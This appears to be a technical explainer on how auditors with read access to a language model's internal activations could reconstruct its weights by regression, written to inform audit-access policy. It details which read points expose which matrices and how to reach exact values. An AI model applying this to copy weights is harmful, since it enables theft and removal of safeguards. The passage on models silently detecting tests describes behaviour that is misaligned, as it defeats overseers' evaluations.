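# Reconstructing model weights from read access to intermediate activations

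## What an auditor who can read activations sees

Weight reconstruction means recovering a neural network's weights from records of what the network computes while it runs. The weights, or parameters, are numbers that the network learns during training. Most of them are in matrices, and they stay the same no matter who uses the network or for what purpose. An activation is a vector, or list of numbers, that the network computes at some internal point while it processes a particular input.

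Anyone who holds a language model's weights can run it, retrain it and remove its safeguards without the developer's knowledge, so companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models on their own servers. Outside auditors, who test these models for dangerous abilities or deceptive behaviour, increasingly ask to read the activations. Activations can sometimes be used to reconstruct the weights, even though they seem safer to share. Much of a network's computation happens in linear layers, which compute y = Wx + b, where x is the input vector, y is the output vector, W is a matrix of weights and b is another vector of weights, which many models omit. An auditor who records x and y for enough inputs can solve for W by regression, the standard method for fitting a line to data. Whether a given audit arrangement allows this depends on which vectors the auditor may record.

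### One token through a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token in an embedding matrix that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. That row becomes the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector that later parts of the model read from and add to. In Llama 3 8B, a model whose weights Meta has published, this vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 blocks that have the same design but different weights.

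When the token "sat" in "The cat sat" enters a block, the model normalises its vector by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries and multiplying each entry by a learned gain. The vector then goes to attention, the only part of the block where information passes between tokens. Three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, turn the normalised vector into a query, a key and a value. Llama then rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on the token's position, which uses no learned weights. The model takes the dot product of the query of "sat" with the keys of "The", "cat" and "sat" itself, divides the results by √d_k, where d_k is the length of a key, and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. If these numbers are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the result is 0.1 times the value vector of "The", plus 0.7 times that of "cat", plus 0.2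 times that of "sat". Many units called attention heads do this in parallel. A fourth matrix, W_O, combines the heads' outputs into one vector of 4,096 entries, which the model adds to the residual stream.

The second half of the block is the feed-forward layer, which works on each token separately. After another normalisation, two matrices (one in older designs) each expand the vector to 14,336 entries. The model passes one of the two results through a fixed non-linear function and multiplies it by the other, entry by entry. Researchers often call the entries of the resulting vector neurons. A last matrix, W_down, reduces this vector to 4,096 entries, and the model adds the result to the residual stream. After the final block, the model normalises once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each of 128,256 possible next tokens. Softmax turns the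 scores into probabilities.

Leaving aside the constant b, a step is linear if doubling its input doubles its output and if adding two inputs adds their outputs. Normalisation is not linear, because doubling its input leaves its output the same.

| Step | Linear? | Values available for recording |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding look-up | Yes (it selects a row) | Starting vector of the residual stream |
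| Normalisation | No | Vector before and after |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V | Yes | Normalised vector going in; queries, keys and values coming out |
| Softmax in attention | No | Attention pattern of each head |
| W_O | Yes | Head outputs going in; addition to the residual stream coming out |
| Expanding feed-forward matrices | Yes | Normalised vector going in; wide vectors coming out |
| Non-linear function and entry-by-entry product | No | Neuron values |
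| W_down | Yes | Neuron values going in; addition to the residual stream coming out |
| Unembedding | Yes | Final normalised vector going in; logits coming out |

Software that runs a model can copy the vector at any of these places. A read point is a place where an outsider is allowed to do this. Nearly every weight belongs to a linear step. Llama 3 8B has roughly 8.03 billion weights, and only about 266,000 of them, the gains used in normalisation, lie outside the matrices. The feed-forward matrices hold about 70% of the total. Softmax and the non-linear function have no weights, and their formulas are public. The steps that regression cannot handle directly therefore have almost no weights to recover.

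### Why auditors ask for activations

A model's written output is an incomplete record of what it computes. Auditors worry about this most when a model may have evaluation awareness, meaning that it distinguishes tests from ordinary use and behaves better in the tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) cites Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, in which probes and an activation-reading tool found unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wants evaluators to receive intermediate activations by default wherever there is reason to suspect such awareness. Apollo would itself benefit from this access, though the figures come from Anthropic, the model's developer.

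*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that puts activations into words. Anthropic used it in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. One copy of the model takes a vector from the residual stream and writes a short description of it. A second, shortened copy turns the description back into a vector, and training rewards the pair when the new vector is close to the original. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was going to retire it and was having an affair. The model did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the description of its activations included the words "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The tool's descriptions contain many false details about the text the model was processing, and Fraser-Taliente and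 colleagues trust themes that recur over several tokens more than any single claim.

A probe is a simpler instrument, a small classifier that learns to detect one property from activations. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes to tell lies from honest replies in four open-weight language models. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random lie above a random honest reply, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. With 100 transcripts and activations from the layer nearest the output, the probes averaged 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and no activations, they averaged 0.90. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, although scores for one of the four models, Mistral, kept improving with deeper layers. On kinds of lie absent from the training data, even probes with every layer and the most data averaged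 only 0.67, and for some of these kinds more access made the probes worse.

The two methods also need very different amounts of access. Goyal and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens of a reply and compressed them to 256 numbers for the probe. The description tool takes whole vectors and needs them for a large body of text during training. It also starts from copies of the model itself, so an outsider could hardly build it in this form without the developer's help. An auditor who asks for "activations" may mean either level of access.

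### Reading, computing on and changing internals

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, split access into finer permissions. One permission is for inspecting parameters (the weights themselves), and another is for inspecting activations and attention (the neuron values and attention patterns that a given input produces). They also list the residual stream separately, along with gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect some measure of the model's performance.

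Their scheme also permits custom function insertion, where the researcher runs their own calculation on the internals without changing the values. A probe is one example. Bucknall and Trager point out that training one may not require the researcher to see the exact activations, since the calculation can run on the developer's side. The researchers they interviewed disagreed about how much of the model could be kept hidden this way. One thought that outsiders could map where a model handles a piece of information without knowing the activation values. Another expected any such arrangement to reveal the number and sizes of the model's components.

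Modifying, the other half of the scheme, covers changes to activations during a run, including changes made by a custom function. In an ablation, for instance, the researcher sets part of the model to zero, or to its average value, and observes the effect on behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description of a planned rhyme so that "rabbit" became "mouse", converted the edit into a vector and added it to the residual stream. This changed the rhyme about half the time. A researcher can modify activations without inspecting them, for example by zeroing out a component without learning what was in it. Read-only access lets a researcher record activations but not change them, while intervention access lets a researcher change them and observe the effect.

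These distinctions help with weight reconstruction, but they sort permissions by the kind of number involved, while regression depends on whether the auditor can record both the input and the output of the same matrix. The taxonomy lists neuron values and the residual stream separately, but an auditor needs both to get the input and output of W_down. The neuron values give the input, and reading the residual stream just before and just after the feed-forward layer gives the output.

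### The same permission under different labels

Most policy writing uses coarser terms from software testing: black-box for access to inputs and outputs only, white-box for full access, and grey-box for anything in between. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) added de facto white-box access, under which an auditor can run any analysis on a model's internals through an interface but cannot copy the weights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) split access to activations across two levels. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report from the British defence institute RUSI, distinguished read access from write access.

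| Scheme | Recording activations | Changing activations | Obtaining the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucknall and Trager | Inspecting | Modifying | Inspecting parameters, a separate permission |
| Casper and colleagues | Grey-box | De facto white-box or white-box | White-box only |
| Charnock and colleagues | Grey-box to observe inner activations; white-box for full access to activations and gradients | White-box | Absent from the list of white-box methods |
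| Hurel and colleagues | Grey-box for selected activations; white-box for all internal states | White-box | White-box |

Other papers define these access levels differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) classes both full activations and weights as white-box access. *Position* (2026), a critique of safety claims that rest on behavioural tests, classes both activations and gradients as grey-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access covers logs, prompts and records of tool use but no model internals, and white-box access means having the weights, so an auditor who can read only activations fits no category.

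So a contract for "grey-box access" may include a view of every layer or of none, and "white-box access" may or may not include the weights. Risk ratings can be just as unclear. Hurel and colleagues give read access to weights and activations a single rating, a high risk for model theft, because someone might copy the weights directly. A developer who proposes to share only activations cannot tell from this rating whether the risk is still high.

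### Why keeping the weights on the server does not settle the matter

De facto white-box access assumes that auditors can do their work while the weights stay where they are. Casper and colleagues favour such access, but they wrote that a ban on sharing weights is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for the goal of preventing anyone from easily reconstructing the system. It is unnecessary because sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to pose much of a security risk, and insufficient because other data can stand in for the weights, such as the product of weights with the activations that feed into them.

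If the activation multiplied by a weight is 2 and the auditor also learns that the product is 6, the weight must be 3. A recording of a layer's output reveals less, because each entry is a sum of thousands of such products, and separating them takes recordings from many tokens. Casper and colleagues said only that sharing the products "may allow" reconstruction. They reported no experiment and did not estimate how much data it would require.

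Charnock and colleagues repeated the warning two years later. Citing earlier extraction research, they wrote that access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reverse engineer a model and might expose its internal parameters. They added that developers can reduce the risk by using interfaces that keep the parameters on their own servers. This prevents direct copying, but by the reasoning of Casper and colleagues, an auditor might still work out something about the parameters from the numbers the interface returns. A more recent proposal, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, combines an interface that withholds the raw parameters with controls on egress, meaning data that leaves the developer's environment. The added controls suggest that withholding the parameters is not enough on its own.

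An auditor with read-only, grey-box access learns very little about the weights if they can only send a probe to the developer's server and get back a single score for each conversation. If they can instead download the exact input and output vectors of every matrix, for as many tokens as they like, they have the data needed to recover the whole model's weights by regression. Most real proposals fall somewhere between the two, and the usual labels do not show where. Whoever has to approve one must therefore judge how close its specific permissions come to handing over the weights.

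## Solving for one layer's weights from its inputs and outputs

Suppose an auditor has recorded the exact input and output vectors of one linear layer for n tokens. The layer takes in d numbers and gives out m. The auditor can stack the inputs as the rows of a matrix X, which has n rows and d columns, and the outputs as the rows of a matrix Y, which has n rows and m columns. Statisticians call X the design matrix. Leaving aside the constant b, one equation covers the whole recording:

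Y = XW

Here W is the transpose of the matrix in y = Wx, so the weights for each output form a column instead of a row. The auditor has X and Y and wants W.

Each column of W affects only one column of Y, so the problem splits into m separate regressions that share the same X. Every token adds one equation to each regression. An expanding feed-forward matrix in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 inputs and 14,336 outputs, or about 59 million weights. Each token supplies 14,336 equations, so in the best case 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words of English, are enough to solve for the whole matrix.

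### When the recording allows only one answer

The best case requires X to have full column rank, meaning that no column of X is a linear combination of the others. Suppose two matrices W and W′ both fit the recording. Then XW = XW′, so X(W − W′) = 0. If X has full column rank, it maps only the zero vector to zero, so every column of W − W′ is zero and W = W′. Otherwise, some non-zero vector v satisfies Xv = 0, and the auditor could add any multiple of v to any column of W and still match every recorded output.

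The auditor needs at least as many independent inputs as the layer has input dimensions, because an input matrix with d columns needs at least d independent rows to reach rank d. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, give the same minimum for transformer layers, but add that it assumes a full-rank weight matrix. The minimum holds whatever the rank of W, because if the inputs have no component along a direction v, the outputs contain no information about what W does to v.

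If the layer also adds a constant b, the auditor adds a column of ones to X and treats b as an extra row of W. Each output then has d + 1 unknowns, so the minimum number of tokens rises by one.

In practice the auditor records more than d tokens, and the recorded numbers contain small rounding errors, so no W fits all of them exactly. Least squares picks the matrix Ŵ with the smallest sum of squared differences between XŴ and Y. Setting the derivative of that sum to zero gives XᵀXŴ = XᵀY, and if X has full column rank the solution is

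Ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

The matrix (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ is the pseudo-inverse of X. If the recording is exact, substituting XW for Y makes XᵀX cancel and leaves Ŵ = W. TU Delft's *Least-squares solutions*, a textbook chapter, proves that a least-squares solution always exists and that it is unique only if the columns are independent. In one example, the first column is the sum of the other two, and the solutions (3, −1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) fit the data equally well. In such cases, a more general form of the pseudo-inverse returns the smallest least-squares solution, which has zero weight along every direction missing from the inputs.

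For the Llama matrix and 10,000 tokens, the calculation takes about two trillion operations, which a laptop can finish in a minute or so. The formula needs only XᵀX and XᵀY, which are sums over tokens, so an auditor can build them up one token at a time and discard each token's vectors. A developer who lets an auditor export these two sums, but no individual activations, has therefore still revealed everything the formula uses.

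### An example with two weights

Take a layer with two inputs, and let the first row of its matrix in y = Wx be (2, −1). An auditor who does not know this row records the inputs (1, 2) and (3, 1), for which the first output is 0 and 5. Calling the unknown weights p and q, the auditor has

p + 2q = 0
3p + q = 5

The first equation gives p = −2q. Substituting this into the second gives −5q = 5, so q = −1 and p = 2, which are exactly correct.

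Suppose the auditor records the inputs (1, 2) and (1.01, 2) instead. The true outputs are 0 and 0.02. These inputs are also independent, so exact outputs would again give (2, −1). But if the recording software rounds outputs to the nearest 0.05, both become 0, which is an error of 0.02 in the second. The equations are then p + 2q = 0 and 1.01p + 2q = 0, and their only solution is (0, 0). With the original inputs, an error of 0.02 in the second output would have given (2.008, −1.004).

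The singular values of X explain the difference, since its rank is two in both cases. Each singular value measures how strongly the recorded inputs cover one of d perpendicular directions. It is the square root of the sum, over all tokens, of the squared component along that direction. For (1, 2) and (3, 1) the singular values are about 3.6 and 1.4. For (1, 2) and (1.01, 2) they are about 3.2 and 0.006, because both inputs point almost the same way and barely cover the perpendicular direction. That direction is very close to (2, −1), the row the auditor is looking for.

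The condition number of X is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. It is 2.6 for the first pair of inputs and 501 for the second. *Generalizing the Condition number to Full Rank Least Squares*, a set of lecture notes, shows that when errors are small, the relative error in the solution is at most about the condition number times the relative errors in the outputs and inputs. If the best fit still misses the outputs, as when an auditor fits a linear model to a nonlinear step, the bound for input errors also includes a term proportional to the square of the condition number.

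In the example, the rounding error was 0.28% of the largest output that weights of this size could produce from these inputs. Multiplying by 501 gives a bound of about 140% on the error in the weights, and the actual error was 100%.

Li and colleagues met the same problem when attacking a form of encrypted computation that shows the customer each layer's activations in scrambled order. To match up the scrambled entries, they needed vectors that were almost equal, so they sent the same prompt many times and relied on the tiny random errors that the encryption adds. This made the rows of X nearly identical. To compensate, they collected 16 times as many vectors as the model's largest dimension and discarded the smallest singular values before inverting.

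Discarding a direction sets the weights along it to zero, but keeping it multiplies the numerical errors there, so the best cut-off is in between. Li and colleagues tried limits on the condition number from 10⁵ to 10⁹. As they raised the limit and kept more directions, the error in the weights fell and then rose, with 10⁷ working best in most cases. Less precise arithmetic sometimes gave better weights because its larger random errors made the inputs more varied. An auditor who can record unscrambled activations can get varied inputs by using varied text, and so has no reason to repeat a prompt.

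### Errors in the recorded outputs

Suppose each recorded output contains an independent random error with mean zero and variance σ². Least squares then gives the right weights on average, and the covariance matrix of the estimated weights for each output is

σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹

Lancaster University's *Variance of least squares estimator* derives this formula in a few lines. The typical error along a direction with singular value s is σ/s.

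The formula reproduces the failure in the hand-worked example. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.014. For the inputs (1, 2) and (1.01, 2), the formula gives typical errors of 2.0 and 1.0 in the two weights, which is the size of the auditor's error. For (1, 2) and (3, 1), the typical errors are 0.006 and 0.009.

If new tokens resemble the old ones, every singular value grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so a hundred times as much text cuts the error to a tenth. For the same reason, if the inputs are typically 100 times smaller along one direction than along another, the auditor needs 10,000 times as many tokens to learn the weights equally well along the first direction.

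All this depends on the errors being independent. A model that processes the same prompt twice will usually produce the same outputs and round them the same way, so averaging the two runs doesn't reduce the error. Different prompts give different rounding errors, which average out. Random noise that a developer adds afresh on each run also averages out, even when the prompt is the same.

### Errors in the recorded inputs

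Errors in X do more lasting harm than errors in Y. The blog post *simulation to understand measurement error in regression* (2024) explains that an error in y adds to the random error the regression already allows for. An error in x spreads the points out sideways without moving them up or down, which flattens the fitted line.

*Bias of the OLS estimator when the regressor is measured with error* (Sørensen, 2025) shows that, for a single input x, the estimate approaches the true weight multiplied by var(x)/(var(x) + var(e)), where e is the error in x. If the true weight is 2, the variance of the input is 1 and the variance of the error is 0.25, the estimate approaches 1.6, and more tokens make the auditor more certain of that value without bringing it closer to 2.

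With many inputs, as Abel (2018), in *Classical Measurement Error with Several Regressors*, sets out, the estimate approaches

(V + Σ)⁻¹Vβ

where β is the true column of weights, V is the covariance matrix of the true inputs and Σ is that of the errors. Part of the effect is a general shrinkage. The rest is what Abel calls weight shifting, in which one input picks up some of the influence of another that the auditor measured badly. A weight whose true value is zero can come out non-zero for this reason.

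If the input errors are equally large in every direction, they shrink the estimate most along directions where the inputs vary least, so the auditor can learn little about the weights there. With an error variance of 0.01, the estimate keeps 99% of the true value along a direction where the inputs have variance 1, half where they have variance 0.01, and about 1% where they have variance 0.0001.

An auditor who knows how large the errors are can undo the shrinkage by subtracting Σ from the recording's estimate of V + Σ to recover V. This works well for strong directions, but for weak ones it means subtracting two nearly equal numbers, so small inaccuracies in either dominate the result. Adding noise to exported inputs therefore gives a developer less protection than the uncorrected formula implies, particularly if the developer publishes the noise level so that auditors can interpret their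 results.

If the model itself rounds a vector before multiplying it by W, and the auditor records the rounded vector, the recording is exact. X contains errors when the export is coarser than the model's own arithmetic, or when the auditor has no read point at the layer's input and has to calculate it. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) describes an attack of the second kind, which uses simulated measurements of a chip's power consumption. The attacker recovers the first layer's weights, uses them to calculate the inputs to the next layer, and so on through the network. A mistake in an early layer therefore causes input errors in every later one. An auditor who records each layer's inputs directly can solve each layer separately.

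### From a close estimate to the exact weight

A regression gives approximate numbers, but a computer can store only certain values. Many language models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps seven binary digits after the leading one. The available values are 1/128 apart between 1 and 2, and about 0.00012 apart near 0.02. If an estimate is within half the spacing of the true weight, rounding it to the nearest available value gives the stored number exactly.

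In the hand-worked example, an output error of 0.02 produced the estimates 2.008 and −1.004. Each is just over half a step from the true weight, so rounding gives the wrong values, 2.0156 and −1.0078. An output error of 0.01 would have produced 2.004 and −1.002, which round to the correct values, 2 and −1.

A more realistic layer shows how noise and step size combine. Suppose it has 4,096 independent inputs of typical size 1, and outputs between 1 and 2 that the model stores in bfloat16. Changing a weight of 0.02 by one step changes the output by about 0.00012, but the stored outputs are 0.0078 apart, so the stored output would stay the same for about 63 tokens out of 64. The small differences still add up over many tokens. With 30,000 tokens, the typical error in a weight is about 0.000014. Half a step is about 0.00006, so nearly every weight of this size would round correctly. A weight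 of 0.001 would not, because its half-step is only about 0.000004. Real activations are much less evenly spread, so real layers need more tokens or yield fewer exact weights.

Exact recovery is easier when weights are stored in fewer bits, because the possible values are farther apart. A 4-bit format allows only 16 values for each weight, multiplied by a scale that a group of weights shares. Once the auditor has worked out the scale, even a rough estimate of a weight may be enough to identify its exact value.

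An estimate within half a step is sufficient but not always necessary, since an attacker may be able to test nearby values one by one. *Guess My Weight* (2026) reports doing this for a single weight of 1.43 in a 32-bit format, using measurements of power consumption. The first estimate was 33 steps too low, and a final comparison of nearby values found the exact one. This is harder in a regression, because if each of 4,096 weights in a column could have one of several values, the auditor cannot try every combination and must first narrow down the values of most of the weights.

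### Inputs that miss some directions

So far, the hard part has been getting inputs that cover every direction well. The number of tokens is a poor measure of coverage. For example, with 1,024 independent tokens and 4,096 input dimensions, the pseudo-inverse recovers what W does along 1,024 directions and sets the rest to zero. If the weights are spread evenly over all directions, the relative error is 87%, even though the solution reproduces the recorded output for every token exactly.

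Even a long recording can have too few different inputs to determine the matrix if its text repeats. In most language models, a token's vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it. If every test conversation starts with the same page of instructions, the model produces the same vectors for that page each time, and the repeats add no new directions. Inputs vary even less in the first block. In Llama, the input to W_Q, W_K and W_V there depends only on the token itself, because the model applies position information later. A recording that contains 3,000 different tokens therefore has at most 3,000 different input rows in that block, however long it runs, which is too few to determine a matrix with 4,096 inputs.

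Even text without repetition covers some input directions far better than others. Much of the evidence comes from research on quantization, which shrinks models by storing their weights with fewer bits. Quantization methods often choose the new weights to minimize the change in a layer's outputs on sample text. That change depends on XᵀX, the same matrix that appears in the regression.

A common summary is the effective rank, which equals the number of directions when the inputs spread evenly over them and falls as a few directions dominate. At layer 22 of Llama 3 8B, *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) found an effective rank of 5.8 for wiki text and 3.3 for mathematics problems, in a layer with thousands of input dimensions. In an early layer, the wiki text was the more concentrated of the two, so no single kind of text is best for every layer.

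A low effective rank may protect the weights less than these figures suggest, because the inputs can still have a high rank. Most of their size lies along a few directions, but the other directions may have singular values well above the rounding error, and a regression on accurate recordings can use them.

The length of the prompts matters as well as their subject. *On the Importance of a Multi-Scale Calibration for Quantization* (2026) found that the distribution of activations depends strongly on input length, so an auditor who records only short prompts sees a narrow part of the range of the layer's inputs.

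More text of the same kind does not always help. *Quantizing Looped Transformers* (2026) measured the rank of XᵀX in a model that runs the same layers repeatedly, counting only directions above a threshold relative to the strongest one. A larger sample raised the count from 2,111 to 3,588 where the inputs occupied more directions, but in another part of the model it pushed some borderline directions below the threshold.

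Some poor conditioning comes only from differences in scale among the input entries. In large language models, a few entries of the activation vector are often far larger than the rest. *ADMM-Q* (2026) reports that this makes XᵀX badly conditioned, and that rescaling each input entry to the same overall size improves the conditioning substantially. An auditor can do the same, solve for the rescaled weights and convert them back. Rescaling cannot help when the recorded inputs have no component in some direction. For instance, if one neuron is zero for every recorded token, the weights that multiply it cannot be recovered from these recordings.

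LayerNorm, which GPT-2 and many other older models use for normalisation, removes one direction from the inputs. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, so the results always add up to zero. For three-entry vectors that add up to zero, the weights (2, −1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) always give the same output, so they are impossible to tell apart. For example, both give 5 for the input (1, −3, 2). LayerNorm then multiplies each entry by a gain and adds a constant, which changes the relation between the entries but does not remove it. If the linear layer has its own bias, one combination of weights and bias remains undetermined for each output. Llama's normalisation does not subtract the average, so it does not reduce the rank of the inputs.

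Someone copying the model can ignore the direction that LayerNorm removes, since no prompt can produce an input along it. But if a direction is missing only from the auditor's text, another prompt may produce an input along it, and the copied layer would then give the wrong output.

| Problem | How an auditor can recognise it | Does more text of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few tokens | Almost no error on recorded tokens, large error on new ones | Yes |
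| Repeated prompts or openings | Rank stops rising while the token count grows | No |
| Directions that the text rarely or never excites | Singular values fall towards the rounding error; predictions fail on unusual text | Slowly for weak directions, not at all for absent ones |
| LayerNorm | One singular value stays at the level of rounding error for every kind of text | No, but the outputs do not depend on it |

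### Testing the solution on new text

The natural way to check a solution Ŵ is to set some tokens aside, use Ŵ to predict their outputs, and compare the predictions with the recorded values. This can reveal that the auditor used too few tokens to solve for the weights, but it does not prove that Ŵ is right.

For an input x, the error in the predicted output is x multiplied by Ŵ − W. If Ŵ is wrong only along directions in which x has no component, this error is zero. Over many test tokens, the average squared error weights each mistake by the average squared size of the inputs along its direction. Test text from the same source as the original recording has the same weak directions, so the average error on it gives almost no weight to the mistakes the auditor is most likely to have made.

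The wrong solution (0, 0) from the hand-worked example would pass such a test. On a new input of (1.005, 2), it predicts 0, and the true output of 0.01 also becomes 0 when rounded to the nearest 0.05. But on the input (3, 1), it still predicts 0, while the true output is 5.

Quantization relies on the fact that different weights can produce nearly the same outputs. *KronQ* (2026) describes the standard approach, which rounds some weights and then adjusts the rest to keep the layer's outputs on sample inputs as close as possible to the originals. The resulting matrix differs from W throughout but gives nearly the same outputs on ordinary text.

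Testing the whole model's behavior is an even weaker check on the recovered weights. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed small classifiers using privileged access to their internals. On 5,000 inputs not used for fitting or selection, the copies of the two smallest networks agreed with the originals between 98.9% and 99.9% of the time. But when the true weights were no longer used to help decide the signs of the recovered ones, the signs became less accurate while agreement remained high. *SNIFF* (2020), which also studied small networks, found that test accuracy did not change when the recovered weights were correct to only two decimal places. That precision would be useless for a large language model, where many weights are around 0.02, but high accuracy would still not show that the recovered weights were correct.

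An auditor can check the recovered weights more reliably by testing them on text unlike the original recording, such as other languages, computer code or random strings of tokens, and by reporting which singular values were large enough to trust. Solving the problem twice with separate samples can miss errors, because if both samples miss the same direction, the pseudo-inverse wrongly sets the weights along it to zero both times.

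The developer has W, so it can check much more simply, by comparing Ŵ with W directly to see how much of the matrix a given recording exposes. Even if the difference is large, the copied layer will still work on ordinary text if the errors all lie along directions that such text hardly activates, and that may be enough for someone who wants to use the model.

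## Working out which weight matrices a set of read points exposes

Recovering a matrix by regression requires both its inputs and its outputs. If the auditor can't read one of these directly, they can often calculate it from another recorded vector, because the steps between matrices mostly follow public formulas. A set of read points therefore exposes a matrix if it supplies both the inputs and the outputs, directly or by calculation, and the recorded inputs cover every direction.

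### Embeddings and normalisation gains

An auditor can copy the embedding matrix without regression, because each token's starting vector is a row of it. Reading that vector once for each of Llama 3 8B's 128,256 tokens gives the auditor about 525 million weights. In GPT-2, the starting vector is the sum of a token's row and a row for its position. The auditor can recover the two sets of rows only up to a constant vector, because adding the same vector to every token row and subtracting it from every position row leaves the sums unchanged. GPT-2 and many other small models also use the embedding matrix as their unembedding matrix, so copying it recovers both. Llama 3 8B has a separate unembedding matrix, which the auditor can solve for from the final normalised vector and the logits. Attackers can recover part of such a matrix from output scores alone.

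Suppose the auditor can read the residual stream but not the normalised vector that enters the next matrix. The auditor can divide the residual vector by its root mean square, as Llama does, but doesn't know the learned gains. This matters little, because a regression on the vector before the gains are applied returns each weight multiplied by the gain on its input. If the gain is 0.5 and the weight is 4, the regression returns 2. A copy of the model can use these combined weights and set all its gains to one. The constant that LayerNorm adds can be folded into the next layer's bias in the same way.

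A read point on the residual stream just before a normalisation step therefore works as an input read point for the matrices that follow it. If the auditor can also read the normalised vector, they can get the gains by dividing one vector by the other. A single token is enough unless one of its entries is zero.

### Feed-forward layers

In older models with a single expanding matrix, reading the wide vector before the non-linear function gives that matrix. Reading it after the function, together with the layer's output, gives W_down. An auditor who can read the vector only after the function needs to work backwards through the function to get the expanding matrix.

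This is easy for ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If a neuron's value is positive after ReLU, the auditor knows it was the same before, so they can run the regression for each neuron on only the tokens that make it positive.

GPT-2 uses GELU and Llama uses SiLU, which are smooth variants of ReLU. SiLU multiplies its input z by 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. As z falls below zero, both functions dip below zero and then rise back towards it. The minimum is about −0.28 for SiLU and −0.17 for GELU. Each negative output above the minimum has two possible inputs. For example, SiLU gives about −0.19 for both −0.5 and −2.5. Near the minimum the curve is almost flat, so a small rounding error in the output leaves the input very uncertain.

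Each positive output of GELU or SiLU has only one possible input, so the auditor can proceed as with ReLU and use only the tokens that make a neuron positive. The auditor can often use the resulting estimate to tell which of the two candidate inputs is right for each remaining token. GELU and SiLU mainly increase the amount of data the auditor needs, since a neuron that is rarely positive supplies few equations.

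The gated layers in Llama and most other recent models are harder. The value of one neuron is

SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

where x is the normalised input, and g and u are the neuron's rows in the two expanding matrices. An auditor who reads both factors can solve for both rows. One factor and the product are nearly as good, because division gives the other factor.

With only the product, each token supplies one equation in 8,192 unknowns, half of which multiply the other half, so the problem is no longer linear. When g·x is large and positive, SiLU barely changes it, and the product is close to (g·x)(u·x). Doubling g and halving u would leave this product unchanged, and so would swapping them. To tell these possibilities apart, the auditor has to use tokens where g·x is small enough for the curve of SiLU to matter. The auditor can still fit each neuron separately by gradient descent, the step-by-step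 method used to train networks, but it may converge to a wrong answer.

Permission to read "neuron values" thus exposes different weights in different models. In a GPT-2 feed-forward layer, it can expose both matrices by regression if the auditor also has the residual stream. In a Llama feed-forward layer, where the neuron values are the products, it exposes only W_down, which is still a third of the layer's weights. The W_down matrices together hold about 23% of Llama 3 8B's weights.

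### Attention

An auditor who reads the normalised vector and the queries, keys and values can recover W_Q, W_K and W_V. If the auditor reads the queries and keys after Llama's rotation, they can undo it because it depends only on position. They can recover W_O from the combined head outputs and the vector that attention adds to the residual stream.

Some interfaces might offer only the scores, meaning the dot products of queries and keys. If x is the normalised vector of one token and x′ that of an earlier token, both written as rows, a head without rotation computes the score

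x W_Q W_Kᵀ x′ᵀ / √d_k

Attention scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product M = W_Q W_Kᵀ, so reading the scores can determine M but not W_Q and W_K separately. Each pair of tokens gives one linear equation in the entries of M. The attention pattern is nearly as useful, because the log of the ratio of two entries in a token's pattern equals the difference between their scores.

Li and colleagues set up this regression but left solving it to future work, because M has 768², or 589,824, entries for each head of GPT-2. But each head's queries have only 64 entries, so M has rank at most 64 and 94,208 numbers are enough to specify it. An auditor could guess W_K, solve for W_Q by regression, use that estimate of W_Q to solve for W_K, and repeat, although this may not converge to the right product.

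In Llama, the rotation between the query and key matrices depends on the distance between the tokens. Attention scores at many distances therefore reveal more than a single product of the two matrices would. They determine the matrices up to a rotation and a scaling within each pair of entries that Llama rotates together.

If the values and head outputs are hidden, the auditor can still use the attention patterns to recover the product of W_V and W_O for each head. Because W_V is linear, applying it to the pattern-weighted average of the normalised inputs gives the same result as averaging the value vectors with those weights. The auditor computes one such average of the inputs per head, joins the averages into a single vector (12 × 768 = 9,216 entries for GPT-2), and fits a linear regression from it to the vector that attention adds to the residual stream. Li and colleagues ran this regression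 on activations that they had unscrambled. They report differences from the true product below 0.004 for Pythia-70m, a small open model, and below 0.14 for GPT-2, and they attribute the larger error to GPT-2's greater number of heads.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

Many recent large models replace the feed-forward layer with a mixture of experts, a collection of smaller feed-forward layers. A matrix called the router scores every expert, and the model sends each token to only the few with the highest scores. Anyone who can read the normalised vector and the router's scores can solve for the router.

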